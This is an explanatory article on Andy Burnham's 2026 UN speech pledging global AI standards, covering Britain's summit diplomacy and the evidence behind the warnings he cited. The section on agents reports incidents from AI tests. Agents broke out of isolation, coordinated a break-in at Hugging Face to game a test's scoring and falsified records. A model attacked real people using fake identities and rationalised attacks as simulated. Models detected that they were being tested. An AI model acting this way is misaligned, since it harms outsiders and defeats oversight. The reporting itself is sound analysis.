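# Andy Burnham's September 2026 UN speech and Britain's push for global AI standards

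## Britain and AI diplomacy before the speech

On 22 September 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the United Nations General Assembly that Britain would make artificial intelligence central to its coming year in charge of the G20, and would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for it. He was speaking in the general debate, which is held each September near the start of the Assembly's session. Despite its name, the debate consists almost entirely of prepared speeches by leaders and ministers from member states, and no vote follows.

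Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the British government body that tests those models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The G20 is a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It works by consensus and cannot make binding law. Each year a different member holds the presidency, which involves setting the agenda, running the meetings and hosting the leaders' summit, and Britain will hold it in 2027.

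### The new prime minister

Burnham had been in office for nine weeks when he spoke. He was a Labour MP from 2001 to 2017 and served in Gordon Brown's cabinet before becoming mayor of Greater Manchester. He returned to Parliament by winning a by-election in Makerfield, a Greater Manchester seat, on 18 June 2026. He took 54.8% of the vote, against 34.5% for the Reform UK candidate, according to UK Parliament's *By-election for the constituency of Makerfield on 18 June 2026* (2026). Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister since 2024, was already under pressure from his party after poor local election results in May, and announced four days after the by-election that he would resign.

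Burnham stood unopposed to lead Labour. Lawless (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Andy Burnham accuses UK of taking wrong turns since the 1980s*, that 379 of the party's 403 members of the House of Commons had nominated him. He became party leader on 17 July and prime minister on 20 July, the seventh since 2016. A governing party in Britain can change its leader without a general election, and the next election need not take place until 2029. Burnham could therefore still be in office to host the G20 summit in the autumn of 2027, though the turnover of prime ministers over the past ten years is a reason not to assume he will.

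### From New York to Bletchley Park

On 22 September 2023, exactly three years before Burnham's speech, Oliver Dowden, deputy prime minister in Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, used most of Britain's General Assembly speech to discuss AI. In *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly*, Dowden (2023) expected the main dangers of frontier AI to come from misuse, accidents, and misalignment, meaning systems that don't behave as people want. He quoted the statement, signed by hundreds of developers and academics, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

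He wanted governments to write the rules while the technology was developing, and he wanted someone other than the developers to check the models: "Tech companies must not mark their own homework." He did not want a pause, and said he did not believe anyone could "hold back the tide". He offered a summit that November and a small team of government testers, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which he hoped to make permanent.

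Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in late October. The summit met on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the site of Britain's wartime codebreaking. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration. Britain's main achievement as host was getting both the United States and China to agree to it, which the UK government's press release *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) emphasised. Of the G20's 19 countries, all but Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa took part.

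*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The governments made much weaker commitments. They undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, while "recognising our approaches may differ". They said only that cooperation on common principles and codes of conduct might be relevant, "where appropriate". The declaration required nothing of developers, but in 2023 it was useful for governments to agree that the problem existed.

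### Promises from companies

The next summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced commitments that were easier for outsiders to check. On the first day, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure its models' risks, at what threshold a severe risk would become intolerable, and how it would stay below that threshold. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its safeguards could not keep the risk below that threshold.

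The companies set their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and no regulator enforced their promises. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them.

The 16 companies were meant to publish their policies before the next summit, in February 2025. By December 2025 another four companies had joined and 12 had published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Ten of those 12 were among the original 16. The six original signatories that had not published were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, the one Chinese signatory. The best-known American developers had published, but compliance was weaker elsewhere. It is also much easier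 for a company to publish a policy than to shelve a profitable model because of it.

Governments also became more ambitious in Seoul, moving from shared concern to plans for shared thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds for severe risk, such as a model that could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, or one that could evade human oversight. China, one of the two leading AI powers, sent a delegation and joined the discussion, but it is missing from the signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The British government gave no reason for the absence.

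### The refusal in Paris

By the time France held its AI Action Summit in February 2025, Labour governed Britain and Donald Trump was US president again. His vice president, JD Vance, warned delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry. Fifty-eight countries, China among them, signed the closing declaration calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI, as did the EU and the African Union. The United States and Britain did not sign. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) reported in *UK just ‘didn't agree’ with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* that Britain's AI minister would say only that there were parts "we didn't quite agree with".

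A government spokesperson gave a fuller reason in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the text, but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in it and not enough on the harder questions of national security. Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. Downing Street denied that it had followed the US, and Britain signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

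Some observers found this unconvincing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told the BBC it was hard to work out what the government disagreed with in the declaration. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought the refusal put Britain's reputation on AI safety at risk. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously approved, partly because companies would still have the chance to work closely with American partners.

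### Lammy at the UN, and New Delhi

Britain's tone had changed by the following autumn. David Lammy, Starmer's deputy prime minister, spoke in the general debate of September 2025 and turned to AI only after Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan. His speech, which the government published as *The United Kingdom does not stand up for one nation’s rights*, emphasised AI stethoscopes, faster breast-cancer diagnosis and future economic growth. He warned of people using AI for repression and fraud, and of Russian propaganda being fed into chatbots, but did not raise Dowden's fear of losing control of the machines. He proposed investment, partnership and a fairer sharing of the benefits. He welcomed two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss its governance, but asked for no new rules.

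Lammy took much the same message to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The UK government announced beforehand, in *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), that its delegation would promote AI as a source of jobs and better public services. The delegation also brought money for development projects, including a centre to make AI work in 40 African languages and another to give African innovators computing power.

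The British programme's safety work had moved into research funding. During the summit, ministers announced that £27 million was now available for work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put OpenAI's share at £5.6 million and the number of projects at about 60, across eight countries. The AI Security Institute runs the scheme.

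Britain endorsed the summit's declaration, as did the United States and China. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, many more than at any earlier summit. The declaration gained such broad support by requiring little of its signatories, who mostly "take note" of voluntary schemes. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

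Over the four summits, Britain signed what the United States signed:

| Summit | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Signed | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

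Four cases cannot prove anyone's motives, and two allies with similar worries will often reach the same decision separately. But Britain's official reason for refusing to sign in Paris was that the text was too vague on governance and too thin on security. The New Delhi declaration contains no governance commitments and little on security beyond a recognition that it matters. If vagueness was the objection in 2025, it is hard to see why the same objection did not apply in 2026.

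### What outside experts advised

Three days after Burnham took office, the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, published a commentary by Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*. They pointed out that a few companies in the United States and China do most of the advanced AI development, and that nobody knows whether Britain will get access to the results, or on what terms. They worried that the new government would neglect this problem abroad because Burnham's interest was in spreading investment and power beyond London.

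Cavanaugh and Singer recommended treating the two as one job. They said Britain should back its specialised strengths, such as AI for scientific research and young chip companies like Fractile and OLIX, both for growth at home and to have something to offer the two big powers in return for their technology. It should also build on the AI Security Institute. They compare the institute's work to crash-testing a car, and report that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Mythos, a family of powerful models from the American company Anthropic. The institute also brought together more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 governments.

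The second half of that argument is better supported. Early access to Mythos is a privilege, and Britain got it because the institute is trusted and good at testing. The commentary has no comparable case of Britain trading its chips or its science for access to a model. Cavanaugh and Singer also acknowledge problems with the industrial base: some data centre projects face a 15-year wait, and industrial electricity costs three times as much as in America.

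On 27 August, Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, published *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy*, in which Maddox, O'Sullivan and Jenkins (2026) told ministers to stop trying to do everything. They argued that Britain, a mid-sized power with little money, should use that position by working with other countries caught between Washington and Beijing. They put the governance of AI and digital services, together with climate change, among the top aims of this policy, and wanted the policy to inform how Britain ran its G20 year.

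They thought AI was a good choice for several reasons. The AI Security Institute was already giving Britain growing influence in talks between governments. Concern about new technology had spread, even to the Trump administration. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that cyberattacks would probably increase soon. Other G20 members also cared about AI.

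Maddox and colleagues proposed working through "coalitions of the willing", groups of countries that agree on one subject and go ahead without waiting for the rest. They suggested closer ties with Japan, South Korea, Canada, India, Brazil, Nigeria and the Gulf states, among others. This falls some way short of a single set of global standards. One objector can hold up everyone in the G20, but a coalition of the willing can leave that government out. They did not make the idea prominent. The paper's closing recommendations on middle powers include neither AI governance nor the G20, and the nearest item is a "clear line on digital policy".

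They also wrote that Britain should be ready to disagree with the Trump administration on digital regulation, but should expect consequences. A technology investment deal the two governments announced in September 2025 was by then largely frozen because the Americans objected to Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules.

Burnham gave little sign that summer that he would make AI a theme of his own. On 1 September he set out his government's direction in *PM statement to the House of Commons* (2026), covering bus fares, prison places, water companies, housing and the transfer of power to the regions. AI does not appear in the published text, from which officials had removed some party-political passages. Public alarm about the technology grew over the next three weeks, ahead of Burnham's first General Assembly as prime minister.

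## What Burnham told the General Assembly

On the eve of the General Assembly, Burnham told reporters that warnings about AI from people who knew the technology had made him think again, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. He added that he did not want to become a "doom-monger" and would look for a middle ground between AI's benefits and its dangers. He had brought his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to New York, and Downing Street expected AI to dominate his meetings there.

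He also had to think about voters at home. The Labour conference was later that month, his first Budget was due in October, and he was preparing a ten-year plan for the country. In Hits Radio's *Andy Burnham to tell United Nations*, he rejected the idea that Britain was "on the slide" and promised "a really upbeat message". The speech therefore had to cover much besides AI.

### Brexit, Russia and the first mention of AI

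Burnham (2026) opened *PM speech at UNGA* with the ten years since Brexit. He said Britain had lived through the disruption and learned from it, and that it needed to move power closer to people, help them with the cost of living and "embrace the incredible potential of technology". He did not name AI at this point, but he showed the same optimism about technology that Lammy had shown a year earlier.

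He first mentioned AI by name in a long passage about Russia. He argued that national security depends on a cohesive society as well as on military strength, and that Russian agencies had been attacking that cohesion. He said they had used bots, fake websites and falsified newspaper articles, forged the branding of 28 British organisations, including the BBC, and amplified far-right narratives. He also said Britain had evidence that they tried to interfere in the 2019 general election, and that the Kremlin spends about £1.3 billion a year on manipulating information, though he gave no source for that figure. After a sentence on cyberattacks against British companies and institutions, he said, "And we know that AI will multiply the threat."

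He gave no example of AI doing this, though The New York Times had reported the week before that state-linked groups in Iran and China, and a private Israeli firm, were running influence campaigns with largely autonomous AI systems. None of them is Russian, so the report supports his general point about AI better than his case against Moscow.

Burnham responded to the information attacks by announcing a National Centre for Information Defence, which he was asking security chiefs to start work on that day. It would "detect, attribute and disrupt" campaigns by hostile states, but he said little about how. Martin (2026), in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation*, reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, was believed to be leading the early planning, and that the centre could bring together work now spread across several departments.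 Sophie Williams-Dunning of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, told Martin that a more coherent response was overdue, but she saw "a real difference" between a centre inside the Cabinet Office and an agency that answers to Parliament. Joe Devanny of King's College London could not tell whether the government was rethinking its approach or mostly relabelling existing work. Disruption is the least clear part of the plan. Williams-Dunning pointed out that France's equivalent body, Viginum, detects foreign campaigns and publicly attributes them but has no explicit mandate to disrupt them. Burnham did not say what powers the British centre would have, and his office promised more information in due course.

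### From cooperation to frontier AI

Burnham offered to share Britain's experience with other countries facing elections, as it already had with Moldova. He then turned to international cooperation, recalling the eradication of smallpox, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the first meeting of the General Assembly, which Britain hosted in London. He wanted the same ambition in renewing the UN.

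He then argued that Britain could act as a go-between. He listed its ties with the United States, the EU, China, India and Brazil, its seat on the Security Council, and its membership of the Commonwealth and the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* quotes him as saying that Britain could bring people together in a divided world. Britain would start with frontier AI, which he described as one of the biggest challenges and opportunities of the time.

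Burnham started from a role for Britain and presented AI as the first job in it, whereas Dowden in 2023 had started from the dangers of the technology and then looked for a way to govern them. Burnham may have meant both, as he had told reporters that the warnings had affected him. But the order matters a little, because the speech was partly about restoring Britain's standing after Brexit, and an AI agreement would serve that purpose even if it required little of developers.

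According to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026), Burnham said AI was already speeding up cancer diagnosis in Britain and would be key to economic growth, education and security. He also expected it to disrupt jobs and daily life, and to make existing risks worse.

He came closest to describing a method for dealing with it when he cited the 2008 financial crisis. Governments had used the G20 to coordinate on common principles, which each then put into practice at home. "That is the kind of approach we need now," he said, as Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*.

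He also said the G20 plan would "bring together welcome initiatives from others", and gave Norway's as an example. The day before, Norway and Finland had launched at the UN a call for human control of AI. More than 20 countries backed it, but Britain had not signed.

The rest of the speech was about wars. *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN* (2026), a summary on the Newsroom America site, records that he promised to help Ukraine protect and repair its heat and power plants before winter, and urged Russia to accept a ceasefire. He defended his government's measures against Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territory, including a ban on trade in their goods. He closed by promising that Britain would meet "fear and division with unity and hope".

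### What he committed Britain to

Burnham mixed warnings, a principle, commitments and announcements within a few minutes, and they do not carry the same weight. The table lists his main statements on AI and his statement on the information centre, with what each left unsettled.

| Kind of statement | What Burnham said | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | "We've all heard the warnings, which we must heed"; "we have to rise to this moment" | Which warnings, and what heeding them would require |
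| Principle | "Fundamental decisions" on AI belong to "elected governments who serve working people" | Which decisions count as fundamental |
| Commitment | To "put AI at the heart of the UK's G20 Presidency" | How much of the year's agenda AI would take up |
| Commitment | To work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" | The text, the deadline and the means of enforcement |
| Commitment | To bring forward new laws if needed (a paraphrase) | What would count as a need |
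| Announcement | "we are developing a new AI defence partnership with the United States" | Almost everything except its purpose |
| Announcement | Security chiefs will "begin work on a new National Centre for Information Defence" | Its powers and legal status |

Hits Radio's report connects the first of these to warnings from industry insiders that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but this is the reporters' paraphrase. The sentence they quote from Burnham does not identify the warnings, so listeners could think he meant job losses or extinction. Dowden had been more explicit at the General Assembly three years earlier, when he quoted the statement on extinction risk.

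Koopman took Burnham to mean that governments, not technology companies, should make the biggest decisions. That is surely the main point, and it updates Dowden's line about companies marking their own homework. But Burnham specified *elected* governments, and the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia. Taken literally, his principle would deny those two members the authority he wants the whole group to exercise. He probably didn't intend that, and the wording would have to change before Beijing could sign.

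Burnham can keep the first of his commitments without anyone's help, since Britain will set the agenda. On standards, he promised only to work towards an agreement, so he could keep his word even if no country signed one. *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), a Danish report in B.T. that draws on Reuters and AFP, has the words "work towards" inside a direct quotation, so the caution was Burnham's and not a reporter's.

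He was clearer about what the principles and standards were for. He said they should provide "the transparency and access we need to increase our preparedness" and make sure that AI development is safe. Transparency and access would let governments see what is coming. Safe development is a much bigger demand because it would require companies to change what they build or how they build it, and he did not say how anyone would enforce that.

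Burnham also did not publish a draft or set a deadline for countries to agree. Dowden's offer in 2023 was narrower but easier to check, since he promised a summit within weeks and already had a team of testers. Burnham first put forward specific terms on 30 November, ten weeks after the speech, when he proposed the Manchester Compact, an international agreement on four guardrails for AI.

The reported promise of new laws should be treated with the most caution. *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN* paraphrases it, crediting the British government as its source, and the main news reports of the speech do not quote it. It is still plausible, because Hits Radio separately reported that officials had told AI companies they expected full visibility of new models and had threatened to legislate if they did not get it. The promise was to legislate "if needed", which left ministers free to decide that new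 laws were unnecessary. By early December they were putting the international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order is consistent with the 2008 model, but slow progress in the G20 could then delay legislation in Britain.

Both announcements were about early-stage work. The partnership with Washington is meant to protect critical national infrastructure, such as power, water and payment systems. Stan noted that Burnham gave no further detail about it in the speech.

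### The speech and the headlines

Some news organisations made this sound more settled than it was. City AM's headline on Koopman's report promised a "global AI rulebook", although Burnham had spoken of principles and standards. A principle states a broad aim, and a standard is detailed enough to check whether a developer has met it, but neither is binding until a law or contract makes it so. Hits Radio's report opened with a plan for rules "to prevent the spread of rogue artificial intelligence", but the passages it quotes from Burnham contain neither "rules" nor "rogue".

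Coverage of the defence partnership strayed further from Burnham's words. He said "We are developing", which means the two governments have not finished. City AM headlined another story "Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal", and the Washington Examiner's headline for Carter's *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US* (2026) called the partnership an "alliance". The Next Web's headline on Stan's article, which described Britain as "building" a partnership, was closer.

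The *Otago Daily Times* headline "UK ready to lead global push on AI standards" attributes the claim to the prime minister. B.T., citing Reuters, also reports that Britain is ready to lead, but as a paraphrase. Burnham said Britain was "going to step into that role" of bringing countries together, and would start with frontier AI. The paraphrase is reasonable, but it would be a mistake to quote "ready to lead" as his words.

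Burnham presented AI as a danger to national security, saying it would multiply the threat from hostile states and announcing a partnership to defend infrastructure. Hits Radio, Koopman, Stan and B.T. do not quote him saying that AI could outpace regulation, so it is safer to treat that claim as a summary of his argument than as something he said.

He did say something similar later, telling a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI could advance faster than human control, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that at the same appearance he called on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The fear is more specific than the one he expressed in New York, and the principle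 is more demanding than leaving the big decisions to elected governments.

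## The warnings Burnham said must be heeded

Burnham told the General Assembly that everyone had heard the warnings about AI and must heed them. According to Hits Radio, he meant industry insiders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity's existence. This was the most serious of three claims circulating at the time: that AI helps people attack computer systems, that AI systems sometimes act against their instructions, and that AI could end human control or human life. Politicians often treat these claims as one, but they differ a lot in the quality of their evidence and in what a government would have to do about them.

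### Hubinger's estimate and the Commons exchange

The extinction claim got the most attention that month. On 9 September Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that "AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, he added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

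Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned. Coxon accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards self-improving AI, and said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. A week later, Koopman (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* that Parliament had invited Coxon to give evidence.

On the day of Hubinger's post, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked at Prime Minister's Questions about a newspaper report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute. Burnham replied that Davey was "absolutely right that AI poses risks to our national security", and that AI might also help to keep people safer. He said that giving Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the Cabinet table had improved the government's discussion of the subject, and he invited MPs from other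 parties to join that discussion. In AJ Bell's report of the exchange, Burnham neither accepted nor disputed Hubinger's figure. Narayan was less guarded by December, when he suggested that he was worried about extinction, as Lynch (2026) reported in *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*.

The 10% figure is hard to use because nobody can work out a frequency for something that has never happened, and Hubinger gave no calculation in his post. It is best read as a measure of how worried one well-informed person is. People who fear AI are also more likely to work on AI safety, so estimates from people in that field probably run higher than those of equally expert people in other jobs.

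Some people suspected the warnings were a sales pitch. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, wrote that the debate ranged from the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype" ahead of Anthropic's public listing, which could be worth $2 trillion. Frightening claims about a product can advertise its power, but Hubinger was telling future investors that his employer had no plan for its hardest safety problem, which seems unlikely to help sell shares.

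### Help for attackers

The evidence that AI helps attackers is less dramatic but much stronger. In *AI cyber threats* (April 2026), Kendall and Jarvis, two ministers in Starmer's government, told business leaders that the most serious cyberattacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, but that new models were becoming able to do work that used to require such expertise, including finding weaknesses. Ritchie recalls in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that after Anthropic's Mythos uncovered thousands of previously unknown software flaws, the chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event.

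Burnham had all of that evidence before he went to New York. It showed more about what the models could do than about what criminals had done with them. Defenders can also use the same discoveries to fix their software.

On 30 November Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, that month than in the previous six months combined. The transcript, which Byrne (2026) published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, includes no totals. It is clear enough that attacks increased, but not by how much, because organisations may also have got better at spotting AI's part in an attack, or keener to mention it, especially after a suspected AI-enabled attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before.

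### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

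These numbers come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published on 26 August, four weeks before Burnham's speech. It seems the agents were trying to learn how the test scored them more than to steal the answers. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond their assigned task. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents also falsified parts of their own records, though only on a small scale.

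Outside investigators rarely get this much access to an AI company's failures, but the investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyze, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, and Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything.

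A few days later, Cotra said the agents had kept coordinating even after they found the answers. The researchers did not think better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

The British government had its own incident that month. On 28 July its AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. Staff had run a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times, across seven models. In ten of those runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code,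 and the institute found no real-world harm.

AISI disclosed the case on 4 August in its *Incident Report*, and news coverage in October brought it fresh attention. The institute acknowledged that its staff had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safety filters, and that nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, but in others it broke the rules even though it had everything it needed.

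Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often AI agents misbehave. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, under conditions that ordinary users never get.

Anthropic had also reported four incidents before the speech. In each, according to Anthropic, Claude was told during an outside partner's test that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. These incidents are weaker evidence because a model that attacks a real target after its operators have told it the target is simulated has not clearly disobeyed anyone.

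After Burnham's speech, the institute examined whether the same excuse could cover the British case. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 23 October 2026) describes simulated replays of the July test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. In a separate review of the July case, Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities*, 2026).

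Newer models were not reliably better. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published six days after the speech, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two of its predecessors. AISI (2026) thinks these failures matter outside testing because people increasingly leave models unsupervised on long tasks.

By 22 September there was good evidence that capable agents will sometimes break rules, deceive people and work together to finish a task, but much less evidence that they do so outside tests. None of these agents was trying to take control of anything larger, and those that broke into Hugging Face did so to get a passing score.

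### Recursive self-improvement

Cheating on a test is far from ending human control, and many people who argue that one could lead to the other point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human involvement. Burnham did not mention it in New York, but on 30 November he told MPs that it seemed to have come "a lot closer in recent months".

Any program can get better with more data, but recursive self-improvement makes a system better at improving itself. The technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, gives the example of a coding agent that rewrites its own tools. Fixing more bugs as a result would be ordinary improvement, but if the agent also becomes quicker at making the next round of changes to itself, the gains can build on one another. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965 and called the result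 an "intelligence explosion".

AI companies have already automated some of their research. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 cites Anthropic's figure for code. The other figures below come from a letter that the AI Security Institute's directors sent Burnham on 29 November, as reported in Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026) and ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026).

| Company | Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
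|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of research and development that AI leads, with people supervising | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| Anthropic | Share of code added to its codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% (May) | Not given |
| OpenAI | Agents' work that each researcher directs per working day | Half of an eight-hour day (start of year) | Nearly six eight-hour days (November letter) |
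| OpenAI | Cost of research agents' usage, compared with researchers' pay excluding shares | Not given | About twice as much (September) |

The companies produced these numbers themselves, and the numbers measure different things. Writing code is only part of research, and six days of agent work does not necessarily produce six days of useful results. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI's agents fail or need help with slightly more than half of their multi-hour research tasks.

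METR estimated on 5 November that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025, mostly because of the company's own use of AI. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) points out that Anthropic withheld many important data points and had reason to look fast-moving just before its share sale. The warning is fair, although a doubling would fit the growth in the table.

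Faster research could weaken human control. It gives people less time to test each model before the next one arrives, and, as AISI's *Technical primer* explains, it gives AI systems more influence over what their successors are like. The work also becomes harder to check. Anthropic's internal platform runs about 30,000 agents at once, according to ai-monitor, far too many for people to follow.

The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), told Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that nobody has a method for making a model consistently do what its developers intend. They found "no reliable evidence" that current techniques would keep more capable systems safe. Faisal reports that in the institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85% of runs that it was being examined. Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model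 can tell it is being tested.

But the directors were also careful about their prediction, writing that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it and that they remained "highly uncertain". When the Prime Minister's Office publicised the letter, it quoted Burnham going further than his advisers and describing a world "approaching a dangerous tipping point".

The process could stall. AISI notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Self-improvement has worked first in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can easily score the answer, and in other areas scoring could become the bottleneck. The work also extends beyond the United States. A week before Burnham's speech, 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its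 successors* (2026).

### From the warnings to common standards

Burnham has not set out in full why these warnings call for global standards. His speech and his evidence to MPs suggest an argument with five premises:

1. Frontier AI could do serious harm, including to people in countries that did not build it.
2. Developers competing with one another will not reduce the risk enough if governments leave them to it.
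3. No government can reduce it enough by acting alone.
4. Governments can write requirements that would make AI safer if developers met them.
5. Enough governments would adopt the same requirements and apply them.

If all five are true, governments should agree on common standards. The first is well supported even without the extinction estimates. American models in a British government test targeted people who had nothing to do with the test, and cyberattacks routinely cross borders.

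The second has some support from the companies. Burnham told MPs that people in the leading laboratories had said that "intervention is needed", according to Byrne's transcript. That doesn't mean they would welcome any particular rule, but it is hard to argue that the industry has this under control when some of the people running it say otherwise.

The third premise is supported by the concentration of leading developers in the United States and China, and by the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A country that restrained only its own companies might therefore gain less than a year before similar abilities were available elsewhere. The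 spread of open-weight models is also a problem for the fourth premise, because a model can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded it, so rules would have to apply before release.

The fifth is a question about diplomacy. Hours before Burnham spoke, Donald Trump told the same Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" global control of AI.

### Three kinds of doubt

People who don't believe the extinction estimates can still accept most of this argument, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened whether or not Hubinger's 10% is right. The estimate affects how much a standard should demand of developers. Asking them to report serious incidents is a small burden, and what happened in July is reason enough to do it. Making a company shelve a model worth billions is a far bigger demand, and would be difficult to defend without some belief that a catastrophe could happen.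 People with very different fears can therefore support Burnham's pledge, though they will probably disagree once governments have to decide how strict to be.

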